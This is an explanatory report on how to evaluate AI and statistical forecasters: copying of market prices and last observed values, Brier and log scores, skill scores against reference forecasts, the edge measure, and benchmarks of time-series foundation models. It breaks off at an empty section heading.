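# Persistence and price-copying in the evaluation of AI forecasters

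## When a forecaster repeats the latest known value

A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event as a percentage, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. Meteorologists, economists and bookmakers have issued such forecasts for decades, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do too. Researchers collect the models' forecasts on hundreds of questions, wait for the outcomes, and rank the models by how close their forecasts came.

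Anyone can look up a good forecast for many of those questions. A forecaster given the interest-rate question could find a betting market on the decision, see that the price implies 80%, and submit 80% without looking at inflation figures or forming its own view about the central bank. This report calls a forecaster that submits a freely available forecast unchanged a "copier". If the market is good, the copier scores well and ranks alongside forecasters that worked out their own numbers.

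Numerical series offer the same shortcut, since the last observed value is easy to repeat and, in weather and economics, often hard to beat. Copying also happens in practice. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench ranking of AI forecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, they found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the market prices in its prompts.

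### Prices and crowd averages as probabilities

A prediction market trades contracts that pay $1 if a stated event occurs and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely expects to profit by buying below 80 cents or selling above it, so trading pushes the price towards some average of what the traders believe. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, put trading on that year's US midterm elections at $2.7 billion across those two exchanges.

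The economist Charles Manski pointed out that a market's price need not equal its traders' average belief. Suppose every trader cares only about expected winnings and stakes everything. A buyer at 33 cents can then afford twice as many contracts as a seller can, so the market clears at that price only if two thirds of the traders put the chance below 33%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is an extreme case. In their model, price equals average belief when traders have logarithmic utility, a standard attitude to risk, and their beliefs are unrelated to their wealth. For other plausible attitudes to risk, the gap is typically within a percentage point if beliefs are only moderately dispersed.

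An average of beliefs can still be wrong, so a price is worth copying only if it is well calibrated. Of all the contracts that trade at 62 cents, about 62% should resolve to yes. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades and found that calibration varies with the subject and the time left to run. Political prices are too close to 50%, so a 70-cent political contract a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of roughly 83%. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that sports contracts were well calibrated in the middle of their lives but much less so as expiry approached.

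Even so, a price can be a strong forecast. According to *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026), forecasts derived from Kalshi's prices beat the public weather forecasts in nearly every city, even though weather services have far more data and computing power than a typical trader.

Some platforms ask participants for probabilities instead of bets and publish the median or a weighted average. The term "crowd forecast" covers both these aggregates and market prices, and a forecaster can copy either.

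### Scoring a probability

No single outcome refutes a forecast of 80%. Evaluators therefore average a penalty over many forecasts. The usual penalty comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the distance between forecast and outcome. Write *p* for the forecast probability and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and *y* = 0 if it does not. Over *N* forecasts,

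Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it does not (0.8 squared). A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's original version added the squared errors on "yes" and "no", so it ranged from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions is half of that and ranges from 0 to 1.

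The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An 80% forecast scores 0.22 nats if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives 100% to an event that does not happen, the Brier score is 1 but the log score is infinite, so evaluators who use the log score usually cap forecasts just short of 0% and 100%.

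Both scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one that comes from reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is

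*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so her expected penalty is lowest there. Plain absolute error, the unsquared distance between *p* and *y*, lacks this property. A forecaster who believes 80% expects an absolute error of 0.32 if she reports 80% but only 0.20 if she reports 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. Brier's score meets his aim of giving weather forecasters no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system".

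A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what she believes, regardless of where the belief came from. A copier that has seen only the price has no better estimate than the price, so it earns its best expected score by submitting the price. It is reporting honestly, not playing the system in Brier's sense, though its forecast adds no information to the price.

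### Skill against a reference forecast

A raw score also depends on how hard the questions were. Weather scientists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research point out in a verification guide that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right but is of little use to anyone. Meteorologists therefore distinguish accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to a freely available reference forecast.

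The crudest reference forecast is a constant 50%. A better-informed one is the long-run average, which meteorologists call climatology. For example, if it has rained on three October days in ten, the climatology forecast is a 30% chance of rain for every October day. The persistence forecast is that the next value will equal the last observed one. Persistence and climatology are the most common reference forecasts in weather work, according to the National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics*. When people bet on a question or pool their estimates, the crowd forecast can also serve as a reference.

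Gneiting and Raftery give the general skill score as the forecaster's improvement on the reference, divided by the improvement that a perfect forecaster would make. A perfect Brier score is zero, so for that score the formula shortens to

Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, the reference forecast gets 0, and anything worse than the reference gets a negative number.

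If the price of a rate cut is 80% and the price is calibrated, the copier has an 80% chance of scoring 0.04 and a 20% chance of scoring 0.64. Its expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is also 0.8 × 0.2. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25, so the copier's skill against it is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%. Its skill against the price is zero. For the other two references, if the bank has cut rates at 30% of its past meetings, including the last one, the base-rate forecast is 30% and the persistence forecast is 100%.

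| Reference forecast | Probability of a cut | Expected Brier score | Copier's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 30% | 0.41 | 61% |
| Constant 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 36% |
| Persistence | 100% | 0.20 | 20% |
| Market price | 80% | 0.16 | 0% |

The copier submits the same 80% in every row, so its skill score changes only because the reference forecast does. Against a weak reference, it gets a skill score of 61% despite knowing nothing about central banks. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports that meteorologists generally agree on using the most accurate naive method as the reference. On questions with an active market, that will often be the market price.

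### Copying, agreeing and adjusting

A forecaster can have zero skill against the price without having copied it. One that has never seen the market might study inflation, wages and the bank's statements and conclude that the chance of a cut is 80%. If the market price is also 80%, the forecaster's score on that question is the same as a copier's. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, treats this as a limitation of the Brier score, which measures how close a forecast is to the outcome but not what the forecaster contributed beyond a number that was already public.

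Good forecasters also use the market price as a starting point, and move away from it when they have evidence that the price does not yet reflect. ForecastBench supplied market prices to its superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) quotes one of them: "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A forecaster who writes that and then submits 36% gives the same number as a copier, but has weighed the price and would have moved away from it if something had looked wrong.

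When a forecaster that usually repeats the market price does adjust it, the improvement can be too small to detect. Suppose the market price is 80% and new evidence justifies 82%. The expected Brier score is 0.1480 for the price and 0.1476 for the adjusted forecast. Even if every adjustment were correct and of this size, it would take about 6,000 independent questions for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero, so a leaderboard with a few hundred questions would show a statistical tie.

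Larger corrections to the price improve the score more. Suppose a forecaster can split the questions priced at 80% into two equal groups, one where the true chance is 95% and one where it is 65%. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.1375, a skill of 14% relative to the price. Even this improvement looks modest in a table of raw scores, although the forecaster knows much that the market does not.

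A close match between forecasts and prices is ambiguous for the same reason. A good forecaster and a well-calibrated market will often agree without any copying. Dominus therefore does not treat resemblance to a price as evidence of how a forecast was made, and adds that a system with web search may have fetched a live price itself, whatever price the question setters supplied.

If prices are miscalibrated, a forecaster can beat them without knowing anything about the events being forecast. On Le's political contracts, for example, a forecaster that moved every 70-cent contract to 83% a week before resolution would beat the price on average. The correction would be a real improvement, but it would reflect knowledge about markets rather than about any candidate or country.

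### Questions that have no market

Copying the market price does little harm to someone who wants the best available number on a question with an active market, because the price is a good forecast. But the user could have looked up the price for free, and the copy gives them no check on it, because the copy has exactly the same error as the price. Averaging the two returns the price.

The more serious problem arises when a user trusts a forecaster on other questions because it scored well on market questions. A manufacturer may want to know whether a particular supplier will fail within the year, or a ministry may want the chance that talks with a neighbouring government will collapse. Often nobody trades contracts on such questions, so a forecaster that copies market prices has no price to copy. Even a long record of copied prices contains no information about how it would forecast without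 them.

A forecaster that reached its earlier numbers independently is in a much better position, because it can apply the same method to the supplier's accounts or the history of the talks. The evidence for trusting it is still indirect, since the new questions may be harder than the old ones. A forecaster that habitually adjusts market prices is harder to judge, because it loses its starting point but can still interpret the evidence. If its adjustments were large and usually right, that ability may be quite useful. If they never exceeded a point or two, nearly all of its accuracy came from the market, and the user can't know how accurate it would be without a market price.

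How often this situation arises depends on who is asking for the forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters, lists novel geopolitical scenarios, emerging risks and problems with sparse data as what decision-makers actually ask about. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. In its written rationale for one meeting, the system stated that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." The test result is a fair reason to consult the system about interest rates, but a much weaker reason to consult it about whether a supplier will fail when no market has priced that risk.

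## Tests against the no-change forecast on numerical series

A forecaster can always copy the last recorded value of a numerical series, even when there is no market price to copy. Nobody may trade contracts on whether a particular supplier will fail, but the supplier's monthly sales are recorded, as are exchange rates, river levels and hospital admissions. Repeating the last value, as the persistence forecast does, is often accurate enough to be mistaken for skill.

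### Why the last value is hard to beat

Take a series that fluctuates around a long-run mean of zero with a variance of 1, where neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95. Someone who always forecasts the mean has an expected squared error of 1. The persistence forecast has an expected squared error of

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.10

so a copier appears to explain 90% of the variance while knowing nothing about what moves the series. Values far from the mean tend to drift back slightly, so the best linear forecast from the last value is 0.95 times that value. Its squared error is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. A forecaster who has worked out exactly how each value depends on the one before therefore improves on the copier by only 2.5%.

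A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock that averages zero. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that no method can beat persistence on such a series except by luck. They list stock prices, wind speed and wind power as series that come close to a random walk. On these, even good models produce forecasts that mostly follow the last value and improve on it by small percentages.

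*High-performance stock index trading* (2019) reports that repeating the previous day's close of the S&P 500 stock index gave an average error of 0.83% over the period Baek and Kim had used to test a deep-learning model. The model's published error was higher, at 1.0759%. According to *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), researchers still often compare forecasting models only with one another and leave out persistence. The best model in such a comparison may still not be worth using.

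### Predictions that trail the series

Papers on price forecasting often plot predictions and true values on one chart. At normal size the two lines almost coincide, but a closer look often shows that the predicted line is the true line shifted one step to the right, because the model's forecast for each day is roughly the previous day's value. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) calls this "forecasting lag" and illustrates it with a share-price forecast that at first seemed almost flawless.

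Hewamalage and colleagues explain why people miss the lag when they look at a plot. Where the series climbs or falls steeply, the forecast and actual lines are close together horizontally, but the forecast error is the vertical gap, which can be large. The correlation between predicted and actual prices is no more reliable than the plot. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, found correlations above 0.9996 for every model tested on American stock-index futures, and the persistence forecast had an even higher correlation.

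A simple way to expose the problem is to subtract the last known value from both the prediction and the outcome, then correlate the predicted changes with the actual changes. A pure copier predicts a change of zero every time, so its correlation is undefined, and a copier that adds a little random noise gets a correlation near zero. In the worked example, the best linear forecast has a correlation of 0.95 with the level of the series but only 0.16 with its changes. Squaring 0.16 gives about 2.5%, the same small improvement on persistence as before.

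Some researchers instead shift the predictions back by one step and see whether they fit better. *Improving LSTM Neural Networks for Better Short-Term Wind Power Predictions* (2019) introduced a "Naive Ratio", the ordinary error divided by the error after the shift, which is infinite for a copier and zero for a perfect forecaster. *Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past* (2022) similarly uses a shifted squared error alongside the ordinary one. These measures show how closely a model's output resembles the last value, but the best available forecast may resemble it closely too. In the worked example, the best linear forecast from the last value has a Naive Ratio of 39 (0.0975/0.0025) with squared errors. On a random walk, the best possible forecast is the last value itself, so it trails the series by exactly one step.

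Testing forecasts against price changes can also mislead. Upadhyay ranked forecasts made at different times of the same day against the price moves that followed. A trivial rule that the price will return to its average got a rank correlation of +0.35 at 30 minutes. Randomising the signs of the price moves removes any real pattern in direction, but it still reproduced about 95% of that correlation. The highest point of a day's path has only lower points after it, so prices within a finished day seem to revert to their average even when the moves were unpredictable.

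### Choosing and using a naive reference

Persistence forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. If the correlation with the last value in the worked example is multiplied by 0.95 with each further step, the expected squared errors are those in the table below. The last column gives the error for the best weighted average of the last value and the long-run mean.

| Steps ahead | Correlation with last value | Persistence | Long-run mean | Best weighted average |
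|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 1.57 | 1 | 0.95 |

Persistence beats the long-run mean, or climatology, as long as the correlation is above 0.5. The weighted average of the two beats both at every horizon. At 14 steps it has a skill score of 26% against persistence and 24% against climatology, though it uses only the last value and the historical average. A model with the same error would look skilful against either of the usual references but would have no skill against the weighted average.

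Murphy set out these comparisons in 1992 and complained that meteorologists had known the results for some thirty years without changing their practice. He expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if the combination became the reference. Some climate researchers do use such a reference. Lloyd Hughes et al. (2004) describe ENSO-CLIPER, a "no skill" control for El Niño forecasts that combines persistence, the recent trend and climatology. A weakened form of persistence can also serve as the forecast itself. In the seasonal forecasts that Barnston et al. (2010) describe, last month's departure from normal in sea temperatures outside the tropics decays to about 37% of its size over three months.

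Evaluators compare forecasters across series measured in different units by dividing each forecaster's error by that of a naive forecast. The most common form of Theil's U, named after the econometrician Henri Theil, is the forecaster's root mean squared error divided by that of persistence. A value below 1 means the forecaster did better than persistence. The best linear forecast in the worked example has a U of 0.987 one step ahead.

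Hyndman and Koehler proposed a different denominator in 2006. Their mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides the forecaster's average absolute error in the test period by the average absolute step in the earlier training data:

MASE = mean |*y* − *ŷ*| in the test period ÷ mean |*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁| in the training period

where *ŷ* is the forecast. Many people read a MASE below 1 as a win over persistence, but Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the denominator measures one-step forecasts even if the forecaster had to look much further ahead. On a random walk, typical errors grow with the square root of the horizon. The persistence forecast, which is the best possible one there, therefore has a MASE of about 4 at 16 steps ahead. The opposite error is also possible. If the training period was turbulent and the test period calm, persistence itself can score below 1. To find out whether a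 model beat persistence, an evaluator has to run persistence on the same test data.

### Exchange rates, epidemics and armed conflict

The best-known test of this kind comes from economics. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading economic models of exchange rates with a random-walk forecast, the economists' name for persistence. They re-estimated the models each month and forecast the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen and the pound up to a year ahead. The models did not reliably beat the last observed rate, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates and money supply, which no real forecaster would have.

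Epidemiologists did better against the no-change forecast when predicting COVID-19 deaths. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths from dozens of teams. Its baseline used the latest weekly count as its central forecast and past week-to-week changes to set its range of uncertainty. Estee Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that two thirds of the models they evaluated were more accurate than this baseline, and that an ensemble of the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. This was a success for epidemic modelling, although a third of the models did not improve on the baseline.

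In a competition run by ViEWS, a conflict-forecasting project, entrants predicted monthly changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. A no-change model that always predicted zero beat every entry on a score the organisers had devised to take account of both the direction and the size of each change. Johannes Bracher and colleagues later traced this result to the score itself, which often rewards predictions closer to zero than the forecaster's honest estimate. Unlike the Brier score, it is therefore not proper, and the no-change model's win was weak evidence that the entrants knew nothing about escalation.

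### Pretrained models on mixed benchmarks

A pretrained time-series model, or foundation model, learns from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training. Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos are prominent examples. Developers compare them on benchmarks that cover retail sales, energy, traffic, health and other fields. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced one of the most widely used. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on Chronos, introduced another with 100 tasks in *fev-bench* (2025).

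These benchmarks usually use the seasonal naive forecast as the reference, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. It predicts, for instance, that next Monday's sales will equal last Monday's. *t0* (2026) compares released models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, which is built from newer data. TimesFM 3.0 leads on all three. The table below gives its errors as a proportion of the seasonal naive error on the same tasks, calculated from the results in *Timestral* (2026). The last column is for forecasts that give a range of possible values instead of a single number.

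| Benchmark | Tasks | Error of single-value forecasts | Error of probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| TIME | 98 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| fev-bench | 100 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

An error a third lower than the reference is a large improvement that a copier could not have produced, but some of it can be achieved without a pretrained model. On fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues reported a skill score of 35.5% for Chronos-2's single-value forecasts. AutoARIMA, an automated version of a decades-old statistical method, scored 11.6%, and CatBoost, a machine-learning method trained separately for each task, scored 23.7%. Plain persistence scored −16.7%. Chronos-2's error was about 45% below that of persistence but only 27% below that of AutoARIMA.

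Seasonal naive is also the wrong reference for a series without a cycle. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) breaks down results on GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks by eight structural features of the series, and persistence had a lower error than seasonal naive for three of them. TimesFM 3.0's error was still at least 30% below that of the better naive forecast for every feature. *TinyCast* (2026) reports a smaller model that beat seasonal naive on 90 of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, but its error was 8.5% higher than seasonal naive's on a set of exchange rates, which behave almost like random walks.

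A model might also score well because it saw the answers during training. Shchur and colleagues require developers to disclose any overlap between their training data and the test tasks, and replace a model's results on the affected tasks with those of an older model. They also dropped the ten tasks that at least one model had seen, excluding one model whose overlap was too large, and the ranking of the remaining models did not change. The safeguard depends on developers reporting overlap accurately.

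Changing a model's inputs gives better evidence that it adds information. *t0* tested a model on forecasting German electricity prices a day ahead. Giving the model the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar generation cut its error by 51%. Shifting those inputs 16 hours out of line with the prices roughly doubled the error, so the model was clearly using the operator's figures hour by hour and not just copying past prices. However, much of the improvement is due to the operator's own forecasting, so a simple regression on the same figures would be a stricter reference than the seasonal naive forecast.

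### Copying a longer stretch of the past

A model can also copy a whole pattern. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, noticed that Chronos often forecast chaotic systems this way and turned the strategy into a baseline. The algorithm takes the last few values of the series, finds the most similar stretch in the earlier data, and copies what followed it as the forecast. If it runs out of data to copy, it repeats the copied section.

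The test of context parroting covered 135 simulated chaotic systems, with 20 random starting points for each. Every forecaster received 512 past values and predicted the next 300. Context parroting was more accurate than all six pretrained models, including Chronos, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0 and DynaMix, a model built specifically for such systems. It also used about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. Chronos did better when the history was short, partly because it could continue a local trend that had no earlier match in the data.

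The results were closer on four other systems, two simulated and two measured. The table shows average absolute errors over the first 50 steps.

| System | Context parroting | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) |
| Coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) |

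Errors varied widely between runs, so the small differences in error on turbulence and heart recordings mean little. DynaMix also reproduced the long-run behaviour of the turbulent flow more faithfully than parroting did, and TimesFM did the same for the circuits.

Parroting works because a chaotic system keeps returning close to states it has visited before. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance from the current state to its closest match in the history shrinks roughly as *L*^(−1/*d*), where *L* is the length of the history and *d* is the fractal dimension of the set of states the system moves through. For *d* = 2, four times as much data halves the distance. The forecast error one step ahead falls at the same rate. Copying alone can therefore produce a steady improvement with more data, which might look like evidence that a model is learning the system's laws.

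Zhang and Gilpin write that a model that cannot beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. That seems fair as a claim about physics, but parroting is also a sensible forecast when past patterns recur. It relies on the system's behaviour staying the same over time, so it would do badly on a series with a strong trend. The test also used older versions of TimesFM and Chronos than those at the top of the current benchmarks.

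### Financial returns and volatility

Success on the mixed benchmarks is weak evidence of skill at forecasting financial prices. Electricity demand and shop sales have daily and weekly patterns that persistence misses, whereas traders in a busy market have already acted on most patterns they could find. For prices, the persistence forecast is the same as predicting a return of zero.

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, tested six pretrained models and five neural networks trained from scratch on five large American stocks. The models forecast each stock's returns over the next 20 business days, measured in two ways, for a total of ten tasks. Pretrained models did best on eight of them, but the gains over the random walk were on the order of 0.1 per cent, and a statistical test confirmed an improvement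 in only two cases: Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google. With several models and ten tasks, one or two such results could arise by chance. Although the pretrained models were a good choice among those tested, the choice of model made almost no difference to accuracy.

Upadhyay cites a similar result from a 2026 test by Konat and Sarwas, in which four pretrained models did not beat the random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments. Pretraining on financial data may help more. According to Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, Rahimikia and colleagues found in 2025 that off-the-shelf models predicted stock returns less well than standard machine-learning methods, but that models pretrained on financial data closed much of the gap.

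Upadhyay's own test, the most demanding, covered futures on the Nasdaq-100 and the S&P 500, with forecasts 5 to 120 minutes ahead. Five pretrained models each received the past data in four forms, such as prices or returns, which gave 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening the test data, which began in January 2025, and counted a win only if a model's average error was at least 0.5% below that of persistence. No combination met this threshold. The best had an error about 0.7% higher than that of persistence, and some had errors many times as large as that of persistence. A later sample of 39 trading days produced no wins in 120 combinations.

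Most of the excess error came from predicting moves of the wrong size. When Upadhyay rescaled the forecasts in development data in hindsight, the lowest error was 0.35% below that of persistence, still short of the threshold. But the test could have missed a weak signal. Upadhyay also built artificial series in which each price move tended to go in the same direction as the last. When the direction repeated 55% of the time, the test failed to detect even a forecaster that knew the rule. With much stronger signals, the pretrained models recovered part of the pattern at 5 minutes and less of it at 30. The results therefore rule out large, easily usable gains on these futures but not small ones.

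Volatility, the size of price moves regardless of direction, is easier to forecast because turbulent periods tend to last. The usual benchmark is HAR, a regression that predicts volatility from its recent averages over several time spans. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared nine pretrained models with this kind of regression on 50 assets. Without further training, one small model narrowly beat a well-specified version of the regression, although the traditional methods remained statistically among the best.

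Upadhyay also found an apparent success on volatility. At 5 minutes, Moirai 2.0 beat HAR by 2.9% on Nasdaq futures and 1.9% on S&P futures, which met the criteria set in advance. But Moirai's input had already been scaled using a moving average of recent volatility that gave more weight to the latest minutes. Used alone as a forecast, that average beat HAR by 4.5% and 3.2%. Moirai was therefore less accurate than an average already contained in its input, and comparing it only with HAR would have made the average's accuracy look like the model's skill.

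## What scores measured against a reference can and cannot show

On questions with a market, the price takes the place of a series' last value as the reference. An evaluator can divide the forecaster's Brier score by the price's, which leads to the skill score, or subtract one from the other, which gives the edge:

Edge = price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

A positive edge means the forecaster did better than the price. If the price scores 0.16 and the forecaster 0.12, the edge is +0.04 and the skill score is 0.04/0.16, or 25%. A forecaster that copies the price gets zero on both. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores AI agents by their edge, which it calls the Alpha Score, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

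### How the ratio rewards exaggeration

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

Suppose the market price of a rate cut is 80% and a forecaster's own estimate is the same. If it reports 80%, its skill score is zero whether or not the bank cuts rates. But the skill score divides the forecaster's squared error by the price's, which is 0.04 after a cut and 0.64 otherwise. The same squared error therefore lowers the skill score 16 times as much after a cut, so the forecaster can raise its expected score by reporting a probability closer to 100%. Its best report is 98.5%, which earns a skill score of 99% after a cut and −51% otherwise. At the forecaster's own odds, that averages 69%, even though it has no information that the market lacks.

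This calculation takes the ratio on each question separately. In 1973 Murphy compared that kind of skill score with a collective one, which divides the forecaster's total penalty on a set of questions by the reference's total. Both were improper, but the collective score generally encouraged only modest exaggeration, and less as the set grew. The table shows the effect for a forecaster who faces independent questions, each priced at 80%, and agrees with every price.

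| Questions in the set | Best report | Expected skill score from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 69% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 80.6% | 0.02% |

Murphy judged the collective score approximately proper for about 100 or more forecasts. So forecasters have little reason to exaggerate on a leaderboard that pools hundreds of questions, but they would have more reason to in a contest that computed a ratio for every round of seven or ten questions.

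A skill score can be improper because it divides by the reference's score. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the skill score stays proper if the reference's score does not depend on the outcomes. A forecast of 50% meets this condition because it always scores 0.25. The score of a market price depends on what happens, unless the price is exactly 50%.

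### Why the ratio is unreliable in small samples

Even with honest forecasters, the ratio is biased. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives an example with two equally good forecasters of a numerical quantity, whose errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Over *N* forecasts, the expected skill score of one against the other is

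1 − *N*/(*N* − 2)

The true skill is zero, but this formula gives −25% for 10 forecasts and −2% for 100. The reference's error is sometimes unusually small by chance, and dividing by it raises the ratio more than dividing by an unusually large error lowers it. The difference between the two errors doesn't have this bias. Wheatcroft simulated pairs of equally useful probability forecasts and found that, for the Brier score too, the ratio was biased but the difference was not. Anyone who based a significance test on the ratio would therefore conclude too often that the reference was better.

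The ratio is especially erratic when most prices are close to 0% or 100%. For example, a forecaster might give 5% on each of 20 questions priced at 2%. If none of the events happens, the price scores 0.0004 and the forecaster 0.0025, for a skill score of −525%. If one happens, the scores are 0.0484 and 0.0475, and the skill score is +2%. The edge moves only from −0.0021 to +0.0009. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

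Wheatcroft also objects to reading a skill score as the share of possible improvement that a forecaster achieved. A score of 100% requires certainty about every outcome, which is usually impossible. The forecaster that could tell the 95% questions from the 65% ones among those priced at 80% had a skill score of only 14%, and nobody could do better without knowing more about the individual events.

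The difference form also has a drawback, because the size of the edge depends on the questions. An edge of 0.01 is a small improvement on a price with a Brier score of 0.20, but it halves the error of a price with a score of 0.02. Evaluators who report the edge should also report the price's Brier score.

### What determines the edge

Write *q* for the true probability of an event, *b* for the market price and *p* for the forecast. The expected Brier score of the price is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*b* − *q*)², and the forecaster's is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Subtracting removes the uncertainty that neither could avoid:

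Expected edge = (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)²

The forecaster can change only the last term, so the edge is strictly proper, like the Brier score. The formula also shows that the price's error limits the edge. Even a forecaster that always knew the true probability could average an edge of 0.02 only if the price were typically about 14 percentage points off.

Subtracting the forecast's score from the price's score also removes much of the luck in a raw score. If the price is 80%, a forecast of 85% scores 0.0225 if the event happens and 0.7225 if it doesn't, but its edge is +0.0175 or −0.0825. Enough luck remains to make small edges hard to establish. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true edge of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many.

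Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also split the edge into gains in reliability and resolution. Reliability is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Correcting the bias that Le found in political prices, for example, would improve reliability and leave resolution unchanged.

### Why ranking by edge gives the Brier ranking

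*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* proves that ranking forecasters by edge instead of by Brier score gives the same order when everyone answers the same questions, so the switch does not stop copiers from climbing a leaderboard. Vaticinus Research, which published the preprint in June 2026, builds forecasting systems and so has an interest in how people evaluate them, but anyone can check the proof in a few lines.

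Let *A*ᵢ be the price's squared error on question *i*, and *B*ᵢ a forecaster's squared error on the same question. The edge on that question is *A*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ. Averaging over all the questions gives

Mean edge = mean of *A*ᵢ − mean of *B*ᵢ

The mean of *A*ᵢ depends on the questions and the prices but not on the forecaster. Every forecaster's mean edge is therefore the same constant minus its mean Brier score, so the forecaster with the lowest mean Brier score has the highest mean edge.

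In a hypothetical example, three forecasters estimate the chances of a bank rate cut, a merger and a strike. The copier submits the market prices, the adjuster moves two of them by five points, and the outsider never looks at the market. The bank cuts rates, but the merger and the strike do not happen.

| | Rate cut (happened) | Merger (did not) | Strike (did not) | Mean Brier score | Mean edge |
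|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.163 | 0 |
| Copier | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.163 | 0 |
| Adjuster | 85% | 30% | 55% | 0.138 | +0.025 |
| Outsider | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.180 | −0.017 |

The Brier score and the edge add up to 0.163 in every row, so both give the same ranking, with the adjuster first, the copier second and the outsider third. Using a constant 50% forecast as the reference instead of the price raises all three edges by 0.087 and doesn't change the ranking. The collective skill score also gives this ranking, because it divides every edge by the same positive number.

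Giving some questions more weight than others, such as counting questions priced near 50% twice, can change the ranking of forecasters. But the weighted edge gives the same ranking as the weighted Brier score, so the change comes from the weights rather than from measuring scores against the price.

### When forecasters answer different questions

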